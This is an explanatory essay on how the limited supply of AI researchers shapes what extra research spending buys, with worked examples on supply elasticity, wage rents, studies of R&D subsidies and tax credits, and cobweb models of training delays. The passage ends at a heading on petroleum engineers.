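# How the supply of researchers limits what AI research spending buys

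## What the question is and how the argument runs

AI research is the search for ways to make AI systems more capable, cheaper or safer. Companies, governments and foundations fund it, and they spend most of the money on researchers and the computing power (compute) needed to run experiments. Compute is manufactured, so a buyer with more money can usually get more of it. Finding more researchers is harder, because training one takes years and few trained researchers have ever worked on the largest systems.

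Suppose an AI lab doubles its annual spending on researchers from $50 million to $100 million. How much more research does it get? The amount of research doubles if the lab can hire as many people again, equally good and at the same pay, and if twice as many people do twice the work. Economists have an old argument for expecting much less. Competent researchers are scarce, so part of the new money only raises their pay, and the extra people the lab hires contribute less than the ones it already had.

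Beth Barnes runs METR, a nonprofit of 35 people that tests the abilities of new AI models. In the summer of 2026, she said that she would like METR to be many times larger and could raise the money for it, but that the pool of people to hire from was too small, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report.

### Who counts as a researcher

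The word "researcher" covers several jobs. A research scientist proposes ideas and designs experiments to test them. A research engineer writes and runs the code for those experiments, and in many labs the same person does both jobs. A few people can also lead a large training run, which means deciding how big the model should be, what mixture of data it learns from and which training methods to use. Salespeople, data centre technicians and programmers who build products on finished models are not researchers in this sense, though a lab's headcount may well include them. "Competent" is vaguer, but a fair reading is that a competent researcher can do one of these jobs at a lab near the frontier without creating more work for colleagues than they save them.

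Estimates of the number of AI researchers range from a few hundred to over a million, depending on the definition. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) counted about 1.2 million "AI talents" by a keyword search of job titles and descriptions in American employment records from 2010 to 2023. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026), by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, defined the world's elite as everyone with a paper at the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, which came to 25,677 authors on 5,823 papers. American universities awarded only 205 doctorates in "artificial intelligence" in 2022, according to the White House Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report*, but another 1,484 in computer science, many of whose recipients could do the same work. A headhunter quoted in 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a Chinese report on the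 competition to hire AI talent, thought that 200 people in China could lead large-scale pretraining, the first stage of training a model. That is one recruiter's impression, but a recruiter at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, told the same reporters that the company's 2024 list of core researchers to pursue had a few hundred names.

Whether researchers appear scarce can depend on who counts as one. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) groups all computer-related occupations together and finds that the gap between their wages and the average wage has been "remarkably stable", which leaves little sign of scarcity driving up wages. The picture is very different if one counts only the people who can lead a training run. It also matters whether one counts people by their training or by their present job. The Council of Economic Advisers chose training, because somebody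 with a background in machine learning may be working in finance and could move to an AI lab. Such a move would add one person to a count of people now doing AI research but would leave the Council's measure unchanged.

### Price, quantity and three terms

Supply elasticity is the percentage rise in the number of researchers that follows a one per cent rise in their pay, over a stated period. If a 10 per cent pay rise results in 5 per cent more researchers after three years than there would otherwise have been, the elasticity over three years is 0.5.

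Marginal product is the extra research a lab gets from adding one more researcher with everything else, especially compute, unchanged. Suppose ten researchers share a cluster of chips and finish 100 experiments a year. If an eleventh joins and they finish 106, the marginal product is 6 experiments, even though the average per researcher is still nearly 10.

Rent is pay above the amount needed to keep a person in the work. A researcher who would stay for $300,000 but is paid $500,000 receives $200,000 of rent. The researcher benefits from this money, but the lab gets no additional research for it, at least until the prospect of such pay draws someone new into the field.

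Spending on researchers is their number multiplied by their average pay. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, based a critique of American science policy on this arithmetic. An extra one per cent of national income for research and development was then about $100 billion a year. If it costs $200,000 a year to hire and equip one worker, spending that money requires roughly 500,000 more workers, and Romer asked where they would come from. If the number of scientists and engineers does not respond to pay at all, all of the new spending goes to higher wages for those already employed, and the country gets no more research.

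Few people would defend a response of exactly zero. The invented lab below is a milder case.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 100 | 125 |
| Average pay | $500,000 | $800,000 |
| Spending on researchers | $50 million | $100 million |

Spending has doubled. Pay has risen by 60 per cent (the price effect) and the number of researchers by a quarter (the quantity effect), and 1.6 × 1.25 = 2. Of the additional $50 million, $30 million goes to the original hundred researchers and $20 million to the 25 newcomers. The lab therefore spends an extra $2 million a year for each researcher it adds, although nobody earns more than $800,000.

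If the supply elasticity, η, is constant, the split of extra spending between higher pay and more researchers depends only on η. The number of researchers N is proportional to w^η, where w is pay, so total spending N × w is proportional to w^(1+η), and N is proportional to spending raised to the power η/(1+η). With an elasticity of 1, doubling spending raises both pay and the number of researchers by 41 per cent. The lab in the table has an elasticity of a little under 0.5.

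A real lab buys compute as well as people. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give the identity for the whole research budget:

growth in research spending = growth in input prices + growth in research effort

Research effort is a single quantity that combines human researchers, the compute for experiments and the AI systems that do research work, with each input weighted by its share of spending. Spending is price times quantity, so the logarithmic growth rates of price and quantity add up to that of spending. For the lab in the table, spending growth of 0.69 is the sum of 0.47 from price and 0.22 from quantity, so price accounts for about two thirds of the doubling. This split is arithmetic, but treating the quantity part as research effort also assumes that labs buy the cheapest mix of inputs that does the job.

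When the budget includes compute, rising pay does not necessarily make research more expensive. If salaries are a third of the budget and compute two thirds, and pay rises by 12 per cent in a year while the price of compute falls by 12 per cent, input prices fall by 4 per cent overall. A lab that spends 20 per cent more then gets about 24 per cent more research effort. Outsiders cannot yet do this calculation for an actual lab. Cunningham and colleagues point out that no ready-made price index fits AI research, because compute prices fall fast while wages do not, and that total staff figures do not show how many of a lab's employees are researchers.

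### The argument in five premises

The full argument, that extra money for AI research buys little extra research, rests on five premises.

1. The number of competent researchers responds only weakly to pay.
2. The higher pay that attracts newcomers also goes to people already employed.
3. The added recruits are less able than the people hired before them.
4. Even equally able recruits add less as their numbers grow.
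5. Nothing else can stand in for researchers.

Whether the supply of researchers responds weakly to pay is an empirical question, and the answer depends on the period and the population. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found the labour supply of American research workers "quite inelastic", but the Council of Economic Advisers regards the number of AI workers as fixed only in the very short run, since people can train, immigrate or switch from other work. The population matters because a single employer can grow by hiring from its rivals. Total staff at the leading labs grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Researchers could still be scarce across the field, because some firms can grow even if the total is fixed, though, as Romer points out, they cannot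 all do so at once. A lab estimating what its own money will buy and a government estimating what spending across the whole field will buy may therefore get different answers and both be right.

Raising the pay of existing staff along with that of newcomers greatly reduces how many people a lab can hire with extra money. Suppose the lab in the table could pay newcomers whatever it took and keep everyone else at $500,000. If the number of researchers responded to pay in the same way as before, its extra $50 million would hire about 45 people at about $1.1 million each, instead of 25. Whether a lab can do this depends on what its staff know about other people's pay and on who else wants to hire them. The Chinese report describes a dinner at which a researcher's colleagues learn that he tripled his pay by moving to another company, and everyone at the table revises their idea of their own worth.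 In late 2025 ByteDance, under pressure from rivals who were poaching its staff, told all employees that it would put 35 per cent more into bonuses and a good deal more into salary increases, and it raised the pay ceiling for every grade.

The two premises about what recruits contribute are easy to confuse. Quality dilution is the fall in average ability as hiring reaches further down the pool, so it depends on who the recruits are. Diminishing returns would set in even if the lab could clone its best researcher, because the clone would share the same cluster of chips and would find the most promising questions already taken. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* gives the textbook version for a whole economy, in which each additional worker adds less to output when the number of workers grows and other resources do not. The remedies also differ, since better selection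 or training helps against dilution but not against a shortage of chips.

The remaining question is whether anything can substitute for scarce researchers. Romer considered the reply that a research subsidy might pay for more equipment even if it could not produce more scientists, but did not find it persuasive. Equipment made up only 5 to 7 per cent of university research spending, and a government that wanted more of it could subsidise it directly for far less money. Compute takes a much larger share of spending in AI. The Council of Economic Advisers puts labour at about 29 to 49 per cent of the cost of training a frontier model, and compute makes up most of the rest. A lab that cannot find people can therefore spend its money on compute instead, or on AI systems that write code and run experiments. The argument depends on how far these substitutes help. Cunningham and colleagues note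 that if AI systems can do only some parts of research, because they lack "taste" for instance, a shortage of people could still hold up the whole, and extra compute would then be worth less and less.

Not every conclusion depends on all five premises. The price claim, that most of any extra spending on researchers ends up as higher pay, depends on the supply of researchers responding weakly to pay and on higher pay spreading to existing staff, but not on the ability of the recruits. The productivity claim, that each added researcher contributes less than the last, requires either dilution or diminishing returns.

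Each claim can be true while the other is false. In a field with a small supply of equally brilliant people and more good problems and chips than they can use, extra spending would mostly raise salaries and bring in hardly anyone, yet each new arrival would add as much as the last. Soaring salaries therefore do not establish that new recruits are unproductive. In a field that thousands of qualified people would join at current pay, but where everyone has to share one computing cluster, a lab could double its staff without raising pay and get very little extra research done. Evidence that large teams waste effort therefore does not establish that researchers are scarce.

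The full conclusion also requires that at least one of the two claims hold strongly and that there be no good substitute for people, since otherwise the lab can spend its money on something else. Someone who accepts everything about researchers but thinks there is a good substitute should expect extra money to buy a fair amount of research, with a larger share of the money going to chips.

The effects described in the two claims also limit each other. With the figures in the table, and recruits who each do half as much as an existing researcher, doubled spending yields 12.5 per cent more research. But diminishing returns set in gradually. If higher pay takes up most of the money, only 25 people join the original hundred, and they crowd the cluster far less than another hundred would have. Each recruit might then do four fifths as much as an existing researcher, and the gain would be 20 per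 cent. An estimate that combines the most pessimistic figures for pay and crowding therefore counts some of the same scarcity twice.

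## How far researcher numbers respond to pay

Whether extra money mostly raises salaries depends on the supply elasticity η. The available estimates of η come from research workers outside AI, including American physicists during the 1980s defence build-up and Dutch corporate researchers around 2000. The estimates differ widely, partly because they measure different things.

### From the elasticity to the split

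If the supply of researchers has a constant elasticity η with respect to pay, and total payroll is B, the number of researchers is proportional to B^(η/(1+η)) and pay per researcher is proportional to B^(1/(1+η)).

| Supply elasticity | Pay after payroll doubles | Researchers after payroll doubles | Payroll needed for twice as many researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +59% | +26% | 8 times |
| 1 | +41% | +41% | 4 times |
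| 3 | +19% | +68% | 2.5 times |
| 5 | +12% | +78% | 2.3 times |

The last column applies the formula in reverse. With an elasticity of 0.5, doubling the number of researchers in a field requires quadrupling everyone's pay, which raises the payroll eightfold.

When payroll growth is measured in logarithms, higher pay accounts for a share 1/(1+η) of it, where η is the elasticity of researcher numbers with respect to pay. That share is two thirds at an elasticity of 0.5, half at 1 and a quarter at 3. Most extra spending therefore ends up as higher pay if and only if η is below 1.

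### What one more researcher costs

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers who each earn $1 million, and the elasticity of supply is 0.5. To get 10 per cent more researchers, employers have to raise everyone's pay by 21 per cent, because 1.1² = 1.21. The payroll rises from $1,000 million to 1,100 × $1.21 million = $1,331 million, so employers spend an extra $331 million to add 100 people, or about $3.3 million per recruit. Of that, $1.21 million is the recruit's own pay, and the other $2.1 million covers raises of $210,000 each for ten existing researchers.

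For a small expansion, one more researcher costs w(1 + 1/η), where w is the going rate of pay and η is the elasticity of supply. This is three times the going rate at an elasticity of 0.5, twice the going rate at 1, and a third above it at 3.

A single employer may pay only part of the total cost. Suppose one lab employs 100 of the 1,000 researchers and does all the hiring. Its payroll rises from $100 million to $242 million, which is $1.42 million per recruit. Its competitors pay the remaining $189 million in raises that keep their own 900 people from leaving. The lab may think $1.42 million per recruit is a good price, but a government or foundation that cares about the whole field should consider the full $3.3 million.

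An employer that knows its hiring pushes up pay has a reason to hire fewer people. Economists call this monopsony. In Lehr's (2024) model of economic growth, inventors choose employers based on both pay and personal preference, so a firm must offer more pay to attract more of them. The largest employers restrict their hiring the most. Lehr estimates that this lowers long-run growth by 0.20 percentage points, compared with a world in which firms take pay as given.

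### Federal research spending and scientists' pay

Later economists usually start from Goolsbee's 1998 study of American federal spending on research and development (R&D). Salaries make up most of R&D spending, so if the supply of scientists is inelastic, a bigger federal budget should raise their pay. Goolsbee tested this by comparing changes in federal R&D spending with the incomes of scientists and engineers between 1968 and 1994, using the Current Population Survey, a household survey that records occupations and earnings. Romer points out that direct federal spending suits this test because the government has certainly spent the money. A firm that claims a tax credit, by contrast, may only have relabelled existing work as research.

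David and Hall (2000) report in *Heart of Darkness* that a 1 per cent rise in federal R&D spending raised these workers' pay by an average of 0.22 per cent in the short run. The standard error is 0.03, so the data are consistent with a rise of about 0.16 to 0.28 per cent.

The effect was larger in occupations close to defence. Federal R&D spending rose by 11 per cent relative to GDP between 1980 and 1984, and Romer reports that Goolsbee estimated this raised physicists' wages by 6.2 per cent and aeronautical engineers' wages by 5 per cent. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (Forbes ASAP, 1999) reports that mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers also gained, while mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, did not. This contrast is some of the best evidence in the study, because a general boom in demand for engineers would have raised civil engineers'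 pay too.

Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of the effect of R&D policy may be 30 to 50 per cent too high because they count higher pay as more research. Forbes ASAP made the stronger claim that most of the money had gone into higher salaries. If the estimates are 30 to 50 per cent too high, higher pay accounts for about a quarter to a third of the estimated effect. The average wage effect gives a similar result. When 1 per cent more federal money raises pay by 0.22 per cent, it buys about 0.78 per cent more research labour, so ignoring the pay rise overstates the gain by 28 per cent.

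Private firms, as well as the government, have to pay the higher salaries. Goolsbee gave the example of a computer manufacturer with no federal funding that has to pay more for electrical engineers because the government wants them too, and so can afford less research. In what may be a related pattern, *Defensive Hiring*, a study of American industries, finds that fewer new firms appear where established firms spend more on R&D, and that this link is stronger in industries where the supply of researchers is less elastic.

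### From the pay rise to the supply elasticity

We cannot tell from pay data alone how many new researchers the federal money brought in and how many it took from private firms. David and Hall worked through the case where the supply of researchers is completely fixed. The government hires as many as its budget allows at the going rate, and private firms employ the rest. When the budget grows, the government outbids firms for some of their researchers, and pay goes up. Pay rises by a smaller percentage than the budget because firms give up more researchers with each rise. An effect of 0.22 is compatible with a supply elasticity of zero if firms cut back sharply enough as pay rises.

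Goolsbee's result is also compatible with a fairly elastic supply. Suppose firms keep their research payroll constant, so that they employ 1 per cent fewer people when pay rises by 1 per cent. Noailly, Webbink and Jacobs consider a response of that size plausible in a Dutch analysis, *Should the government stimulate enrolment in science and engineering studies?* According to David and Hall, the government's share of American R&D funding fell from about 60 per cent to 36 per cent over Goolsbee's period. One per cent more federal money therefore raised total funding by 0.6 per cent at the start and 0.36 per cent at the end. If pay rose by 0.22 per cent in response, the implied supply elasticity is about 1.7 with the 60 per cent share and 0.6 with the 36 per cent share. At elasticities in that range, doubling a field's payroll would yield 31 to 55 per cent more researchers. If firms instead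 employ 2 per cent fewer people when pay rises by 1 per cent, the implied elasticities fall to about 1.3 and zero.

The effect of R&D spending on pay shrinks over time. Goolsbee found that incomes responded less to average R&D spending over the previous four years than to current spending. David and Hall infer a medium- to long-run effect of about 0.10, less than half the short-run figure. If firms again keep their research payroll constant, this implies a supply elasticity between 2.6 and 5. David and Hall attribute the longer-run response to immigration and to more graduates qualified for research.

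Even an elasticity of 3 may leave private firms with fewer researchers than before. In a fuller version of their model, David and Hall assume that public research makes private researchers more productive, which gives firms a reason to hire. Private research employment then grows in the long run only if the supply elasticity is more than nine times the government's share of research workers. At a share of 36 per cent, the elasticity would have to exceed 3.2. They call these calculations "rather conjectural", and the result depends heavily on a long-run wage effect they inferred from someone else's estimates.

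### Subsidies and tax credits in other countries

The Netherlands gives firms tax relief on the wages of their R&D staff. In *Wage effects of R&D tax incentives*, Lokshin and Mohnen (2008) compared the scheme's generosity to each firm in each year from 1996 to 2004 with what the firm paid its researchers. They used instrumental variables, a technique meant to isolate changes in the relief that the firm's own pay decisions did not cause. They estimated that the elasticity of researchers' pay with respect to the scheme's generosity was 0.1. In a later version covering 1997 to 2004, *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?*, Lokshin and Mohnen (2013) estimated an elasticity of 0.2 in the short run and 0.24 in the long run. The estimate doubled on nearly the same years of data, so its exact value deserves little weight.

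The Dutch 0.2 and the American 0.22 also measure different things. The Dutch figure is the percentage rise in pay when the share of the wage that the tax scheme covers rises by 1 per cent. Goolsbee's American figure is the response of pay to total federal spending. Neither is a supply elasticity, and to convert the Dutch figure into one, we would need to know how much more research the firms wanted to do because of the relief.

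Dialogic, a Dutch consultancy, evaluated the same scheme for 2011 to 2017 and estimated that each euro of relief led participating firms to add 70 cents to their R&D payroll in the short term and 90 cents in the long term. But if the relief raised pay, the number of researchers grew by a smaller percentage than payroll did.

Sweden has a comparable deduction for firms that employ researchers. *Does the R&D deduction affect the salaries of research staff?*, an evaluation by the government agency Tillväxtanalys, compared pay changes across companies grouped by how many R&D staff they had before using the deduction. It found no short-term effect on pay, but four to five years after companies began using the deduction, some results showed R&D wages about 3 per cent higher than in the comparison group.

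*The effectiveness of subsidies revisited* (Wolff and Reinthaler, 2008) compared business research spending with the number of researchers across OECD members, most of them rich countries, between 1981 and 2002. Subsidies increased business research, but spending rose by about 1.2 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in the number of researchers. If higher pay accounts for the whole difference, the supply elasticity is about 5. It is lower if part of the budget goes on equipment whose price did not change and whose quantity grew in line with the staff. If salaries are half the budget, for example, pay must have risen by 0.4 per cent to raise total spending by the extra 0.2 per cent, and the elasticity is 2.5.

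Two quite different methods give an elasticity of roughly 2.5 to 5 after a few years. The agreement is encouraging, but each range depends on an assumption about what firms do with the rest of their budgets.

Defence research has been a common test case because military needs, rather than the labour market, drive much of the spending. Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen studied OECD countries over 23 years. A dollar of government defence R&D led to about 52 cents of additional private R&D, according to a summary by ITIF (2021), an American think tank. Private spending can rise while private research shrinks, so this result does not rule out crowding out. Suppose firms employ 900 researchers at $100,000 each, and the government hires away 20 of them, pushing up pay by 5 per cent. The firms now have 880 researchers, but their research payroll has risen from $90 million to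 $92.4 million.

Much of the literature has this weakness. *The impact of R&D policies* (Fornaro, 2026), a review of some 20 years of studies on subsidies and tax credits, measures research inputs by private R&D expenditure, so a pay rise counts as an increase in inputs. Studies that measure research output avoid the problem. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) classified every significant postwar change in the R&D budgets of five American federal agencies. They found that increases in non-defence R&D led to more innovation and, in the long run, higher business productivity. This probably would not have happened if the whole increase had gone into higher salaries.

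### Why the estimates differ

Estimates differ partly because they cover different lengths of time. In the short run, employers compete for people who are already trained, since training new researchers can take years. In *Innovation and Human Capital Policy*, a review of ways to increase the number of innovators, Van Reenen (2022) regards the supply of R&D workers as hard to expand quickly but not fixed, especially in a country that admits immigrants. Over longer periods, the share of researchers in the workforce can grow substantially. South Korea went from 6.3 researchers per thousand employees in 2001 to 15.3 in 2018, and the United States from 5.3 in 1981 to 9.2 in 2017. These figures do not give an elasticity, because schooling, industry and government policy changed as well as pay.

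Studies that compare firms can miss a rise in pay that affects everyone. If a tax credit raises researchers' pay by 10 per cent throughout a country, firms that get no credit have to raise pay by about as much to match the market. A comparison between firms with and without the credit then shows almost no effect. Van Reenen makes this point about standard evaluations, which typically include a separate term for each year and so remove anything that happens to all firms at once. The Swedish result of no short-term effect therefore shows only that firms making more use of the deduction did not raise pay faster than the others, not that researchers were easy to find.

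But a firm may also raise pay when researchers are not scarce. Tavakoli found that R&D tax credits increased profits at research-intensive firms and that part of the gain went to employees, disproportionately to those who were highly skilled, older and long-serving. Tavakoli interprets this as firms sharing their profits with staff. Competition for recruits would more likely favour people other firms were trying to hire. If profit-sharing explains much of the rise in pay, attributing the rise to scarcity makes the supply of researchers look less elastic than it is. Profit-sharing might also explain why pay effects in Sweden appeared only after several years, since profits take time to build up and reach salaries. The effects Goolsbee found weakened with time, as would be expected if a growing supply of researchers brought pay down.

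Average pay can also rise because the new hires are better. If a firm has 100 researchers on $100,000 and hires ten stars on $200,000, average pay rises by 9 per cent although nobody has had a raise. Some of the increase in average pay then buys more ability. Hiring many juniors can have the opposite effect, because their low salaries pull down the average and hide raises for everyone else. Following the same individuals over time removes most of this distortion, and Tillväxtanalys used individual as well as company data.

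Finally, the response depends on whether trained people are available. Noailly and colleagues looked for a shortage of scientists and engineers in the Netherlands and found none. Male university graduates in these subjects earned about as much as economics graduates in 1979 and 1985, but 13 per cent less by 2002. Vacancy and unemployment figures did not indicate a tight market either. In such a market, an employer can hire many researchers before having to raise pay.

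### Whether AI is likely to be different

AI research can draw on a large pool of people with related skills. Only about two in five Dutch science and engineering graduates went into R&D, and the rest worked elsewhere or left the labour force. CPB, the Dutch government's economic research bureau, calculated that adding 100 R&D workers would require 375 more first-year science and engineering students, after allowing for dropouts and other careers. Better offers could instead attract those 100 workers from among graduates in other jobs, though CPB warns that people become harder to win back the longer they have been away from research.

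The 1.2 million "AI talents" counted in American employment records outnumber the authors at the 2025 NeurIPS conference by nearly 50 to one. If 2 per cent of them could be drawn into research of that standard, the number of people doing it would almost double. The supply of researchers can therefore be highly elastic with respect to pay even if few people in the larger group ever move.

Immigration adds to a country's supply of researchers. David and Hall thought it was the main source of extra research workers in the short run, except in emergencies such as wartime mobilisation. According to Romer, the number of science and engineering doctorates that American universities awarded to US citizens each year rose from about 8,000 to 10,000 between 1986 and 1995, while the number awarded to foreigners doubled from 4,500 to 9,000. But a researcher who moves from one country to another does not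 add to the worldwide supply for AI research.

People also have to know about a pay rise before they can respond to it. Around 2000 Romer had an assistant request application material from 60 leading graduate programmes in science and engineering. None provided salary information for their graduates, even after a follow-up request, whereas seven of ten business schools included it in their application packets. AI salaries are now reported in newspapers, so a student choosing a subject today is much better informed about pay than the researchers in Goolsbee's data were when they chose theirs. This should make the supply of researchers more elastic after a few years.

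Specialisation makes the supply of researchers less responsive to pay. David and Hall expected a single technical field to have a more nearly fixed supply than research as a whole, at least in the short and medium term, because knowledge of one area does not transfer quickly to another. The wage effects for physicists and aeronautical engineers, about twice the average or more, fit this view, although defence budgets may also have been growing faster in those fields. Experience of leading a large training run is even more specialised. People gain it mainly at the few labs that do such runs, and higher pay will not create it within a year.

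Some people would do research for less than they could earn elsewhere. *How large is the compensating wage differential for R&D workers?* (2009) estimated that R&D workers earned about 3.5 per cent less than comparable employees and linked this to a preference for the work. If the people keenest on research are already in the field, a raise only pays them more for work they would already do, and the people who could still be recruited care less about research and more about pay. The elasticity of researcher supply depends on how many of these potential recruits there are and what they earn now.

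The formula treats the elasticity η as constant, but η probably falls as payrolls grow, because employers first hire the people who are easiest to attract. The best-known episode Goolsbee studied was an 11 per cent rise in federal spending relative to GDP over four years. Doubling AI payrolls is a far larger change, and an elasticity that fits the first 10 per cent of that increase may be too high for the last 10 per cent.

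An elasticity of 0.5 to 1.5 is a reasonable guess for the first year or two after a large rise in spending across all AI research. In that range, doubling the payroll would increase the number of researchers by 26 to 52 per cent. After four or five years, an elasticity of 2 or 3 seems more likely, and the same doubling would increase the number by 59 to 68 per cent. An elasticity of 5, the upper end of the long-run estimates, would require AI labs to be about as easy to staff as corporate research in general. For the few people who can lead the largest training runs, the short-run elasticity may be close to zero.

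## Training delays, shortages and gluts in other skilled occupations

A pay rise can barely change the number of researchers for several years but still increase it considerably within ten, because newcomers take time to train and few join each year compared with the number already working.

Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What if Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, describe this with a formula that economists usually apply to machinery:

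K_t = I_t + (1 − δ)K_{t−1}

Here K is the number of working scientists in a given year, I is the number who finish training and join that year, and δ is the share who leave. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, and each year 5 per cent leave and 50 newcomers replace them. Then pay rises by half, and twice as many people start training each year from then on.

| Time since the pay rise | Researchers if training takes five years | Researchers if training takes one year |
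|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 years | 1,000 | 1,185 |
| 10 years | 1,226 | 1,370 |
| Eventually | 2,000 | 2,000 |

When training takes five years, the supply elasticity is zero after five years, about 0.5 after ten and 1.7 in the long run. When training takes one year and people are just as keen to enter the field, the elasticity is already about 0.4 after five years.

Real occupations are less rigid than this in the early years, because trained people work elsewhere and can come back. Kuehn and Salzman (2018), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, report that only 38 per cent of Americans with a bachelor's degree in engineering worked as engineers in 2013. Conversely, between a fifth and a quarter of working engineers had degrees in other subjects, and nearly 12 per cent had no degree.

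Even so, full adjustment is slow. In *Enrollment Responses to Labour Market Conditions*, Majumdar and Shimmotsu estimated that after a permanent rise in R&D spending, the Canadian market for engineers and scientists takes two to eight years to get most of the way to its new level, on top of the four years a degree takes.

### Shortages that last while pay is rising

American employers complained throughout the 1950s that they could not find enough engineers and scientists. This puzzled economists, since employers who are short of staff can offer more money until the vacancies disappear. In *An Economic Analysis of the Market for Scientists and Engineers*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Alchian, Arrow and Capron (1958) asked in what sense a shortage could exist. In *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*, Arrow and Capron (1959) gave the answer economists still use. Pay takes time to respond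 to vacancies, so it never catches up if demand keeps growing.

Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, worked out the mathematics for many linked labour markets. For a single market, it comes down to three equations, in which w is pay and t is time:

- demand: D = d + et − bw
- supply: S = c + aw
- change in pay: dw/dt = k(D − S)

Demand grows by e people a year at any given pay, and k measures how fast employers raise pay when they have vacancies. If X is the number of vacancies, D − S, then dX/dt = e − k(a + b)X. Vacancies therefore rise from zero and level off at e/[k(a + b)].

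Suppose that employers want 250 more researchers every year, and that each extra $10,000 of annual pay narrows the gap between demand and supply by 50 people. The pay that would fill every post then rises by $50,000 a year. Suppose also that employers raise pay at a rate of $25,000 a year for every 100 vacancies. Actual pay then rises by $50,000 a year only once there are 200 vacancies. If the market starts with no vacancies, it has about 140 after one year and 180 after two, and it settles at 200, with pay $40,000 below the level that would fill every post. If employers raised pay twice as fast for the same number of vacancies, the market would settle at 100 vacancies, with pay $20,000 too low, but pay would still rise by $50,000 a year.

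The size of a dynamic shortage thus depends on how fast demand grows, how fast employers react, and how strongly supply and demand respond to pay, as Köllő, Nagy and Tóth note. The shortage ends by itself once demand stops growing, though pay keeps rising for a while, by another $40,000 in the example.

During such a shortage, extra money may not immediately bring in more people or raise pay. An employer that budgets for ten recruits at the going rate may find only six and leave the rest of the money unspent. METR seems to have been in this position in the summer of 2026, when it had funds within reach but too few people to hire. Because the going rate understates how scarce people are, using it to estimate the cost of a large expansion will give too low a figure.

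In Arrow's version with many markets, pay eventually rises in all the linked occupations, including those where demand has not grown. If physicists can work as engineers, an engineering boom raises physicists' pay too.

### Students who follow today's pay

In Arrow's equations, more people offer to work as soon as pay rises. Richard Freeman, an economist at Harvard, built the training delay into a model in the 1970s, using engineering as his main example (Freeman and Salzman, *Engineering in a Global Economy*). In the model, students choose a subject based on what its graduates earn now, but they graduate four years later, along with everyone else who made the same choice. Economists call this a cobweb model, after the pattern that the swings in pay and graduate numbers trace on a supply-and-demand diagram.

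Suppose an engineering speciality has 1,000 graduates a year and starting pay of $100,000. Every 100 extra graduates lower starting pay by $10,000, and every extra $10,000 in starting pay attracts 80 more students, who graduate four years later. A boom then raises the starting pay that employers will offer for 1,000 graduates to $145,000.

| Year | Pay that these graduates saw when they enrolled | Graduates | Starting pay they get |
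|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100,000 | 1,000 | $145,000 |
| 4 | $145,000 | 1,360 | $109,000 |
| 8 | $109,000 | 1,072 | $138,000 |
| 12 | $138,000 | 1,302 | $115,000 |
| 16 | $115,000 | 1,118 | $133,000 |

The swings shrink, and the market approaches 1,200 graduates earning $125,000. If a class enrols every year, the first bust is worse than in the table, because four oversized classes in a row enrol before anyone sees starting pay fall. If each extra $10,000 attracted 120 students instead of 80, the swings would grow.

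A cobweb cycle makes the supply elasticity hard to measure. In year 0, pay is up by 45 per cent and the number of graduates has not changed, so supply looks completely fixed. In year 4, pay is up by 9 per cent and graduates by 36 per cent, which gives an elasticity of about 3.6. The long-run elasticity is 0.8. Depending on the year chosen, an economist could find that higher pay absorbs all the extra spending or hardly any of it.

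### Evidence that students look ahead

Students who understood the boom in the table would not all enrol at once. If they expected to earn $125,000 instead of $145,000, 1,200 would graduate in year 4 and there would be no cycle. Ryoo and Rosen (2004) argue in *The Engineering Labor Market* that American engineering students behave more like these students than like those in the table.

Their model tracks the number of working engineers, the number of students entering engineering school and engineers' pay. The National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment* sets out the four equations of an earlier version. Pay depends on the number of engineers and on factors that shift demand for them, such as R&D spending. The number of entrants depends on the lifetime earnings they expect from engineering, the appeal of other professions and the previous year's entry. The number of engineers is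 last year's number, minus those who leave, plus new entrants. The fourth equation defines expected career earnings, with later earnings counting for less.

Ryoo and Rosen tried several assumptions about what students base their expectations on: current pay alone (as in the cobweb model), past pay, future pay, or a mixture of past and future pay. They concluded that students look ahead to some extent, and a model with forward-looking students fitted the data reasonably well. They also found enrolment "remarkably sensitive" to career prospects.

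A cobweb model's good fit to the data is only limited evidence that students are short-sighted. *Cobweb versus rational expectations models*, a study of American schoolteachers, found that a cobweb model fitted the data almost as well as one with forward-looking students, although the two behaved very differently in simulations. A cycle in enrolment doesn't show that students are short-sighted either. *Cyclical Occupational Choice in a Model with Rational Wage Expectations* describes a market in which the number of entrants can rise and fall even though people predict pay correctly and change occupation freely.

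Better evidence comes from cases where forward-looking and cobweb students would act differently. When births fall, everyone can see years in advance that schools will need fewer teachers. Forward-looking students should turn away from teaching before pay drops, and cobweb students only afterwards. Crowded classes provide another test. In year 3 of the example, starting pay is $145,000, but three oversized classes are already on their way to graduation. A student who follows today's pay enrols anyway, while in Ryoo and Rosen's model a large number of existing students discourages new ones. Economists could also ask students what they expect to earn and compare the answers with actual pay a few years later.

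Students probably have only partial information about the job market. *Hometown Labor Markets and Degree Choice* (Mather and Smith, 2024) found that the labour market in students' home towns influences which courses they take at school and which subjects they choose at university. A student who plans to work nearby could sensibly rely on local conditions, but they are a poor guide to an occupation that recruits nationally.

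Results for engineers may also not apply well to researchers with doctorates. A doctorate takes much longer than the bachelor's degree that most engineering jobs require, so students have to predict demand further ahead. Participants in the workshop behind the National Academies report added that official data show a downturn only years after it starts. They also worried that students who overrate their chances of a breakthrough will enter research even when they know typical pay is low.

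### Petroleum engineers

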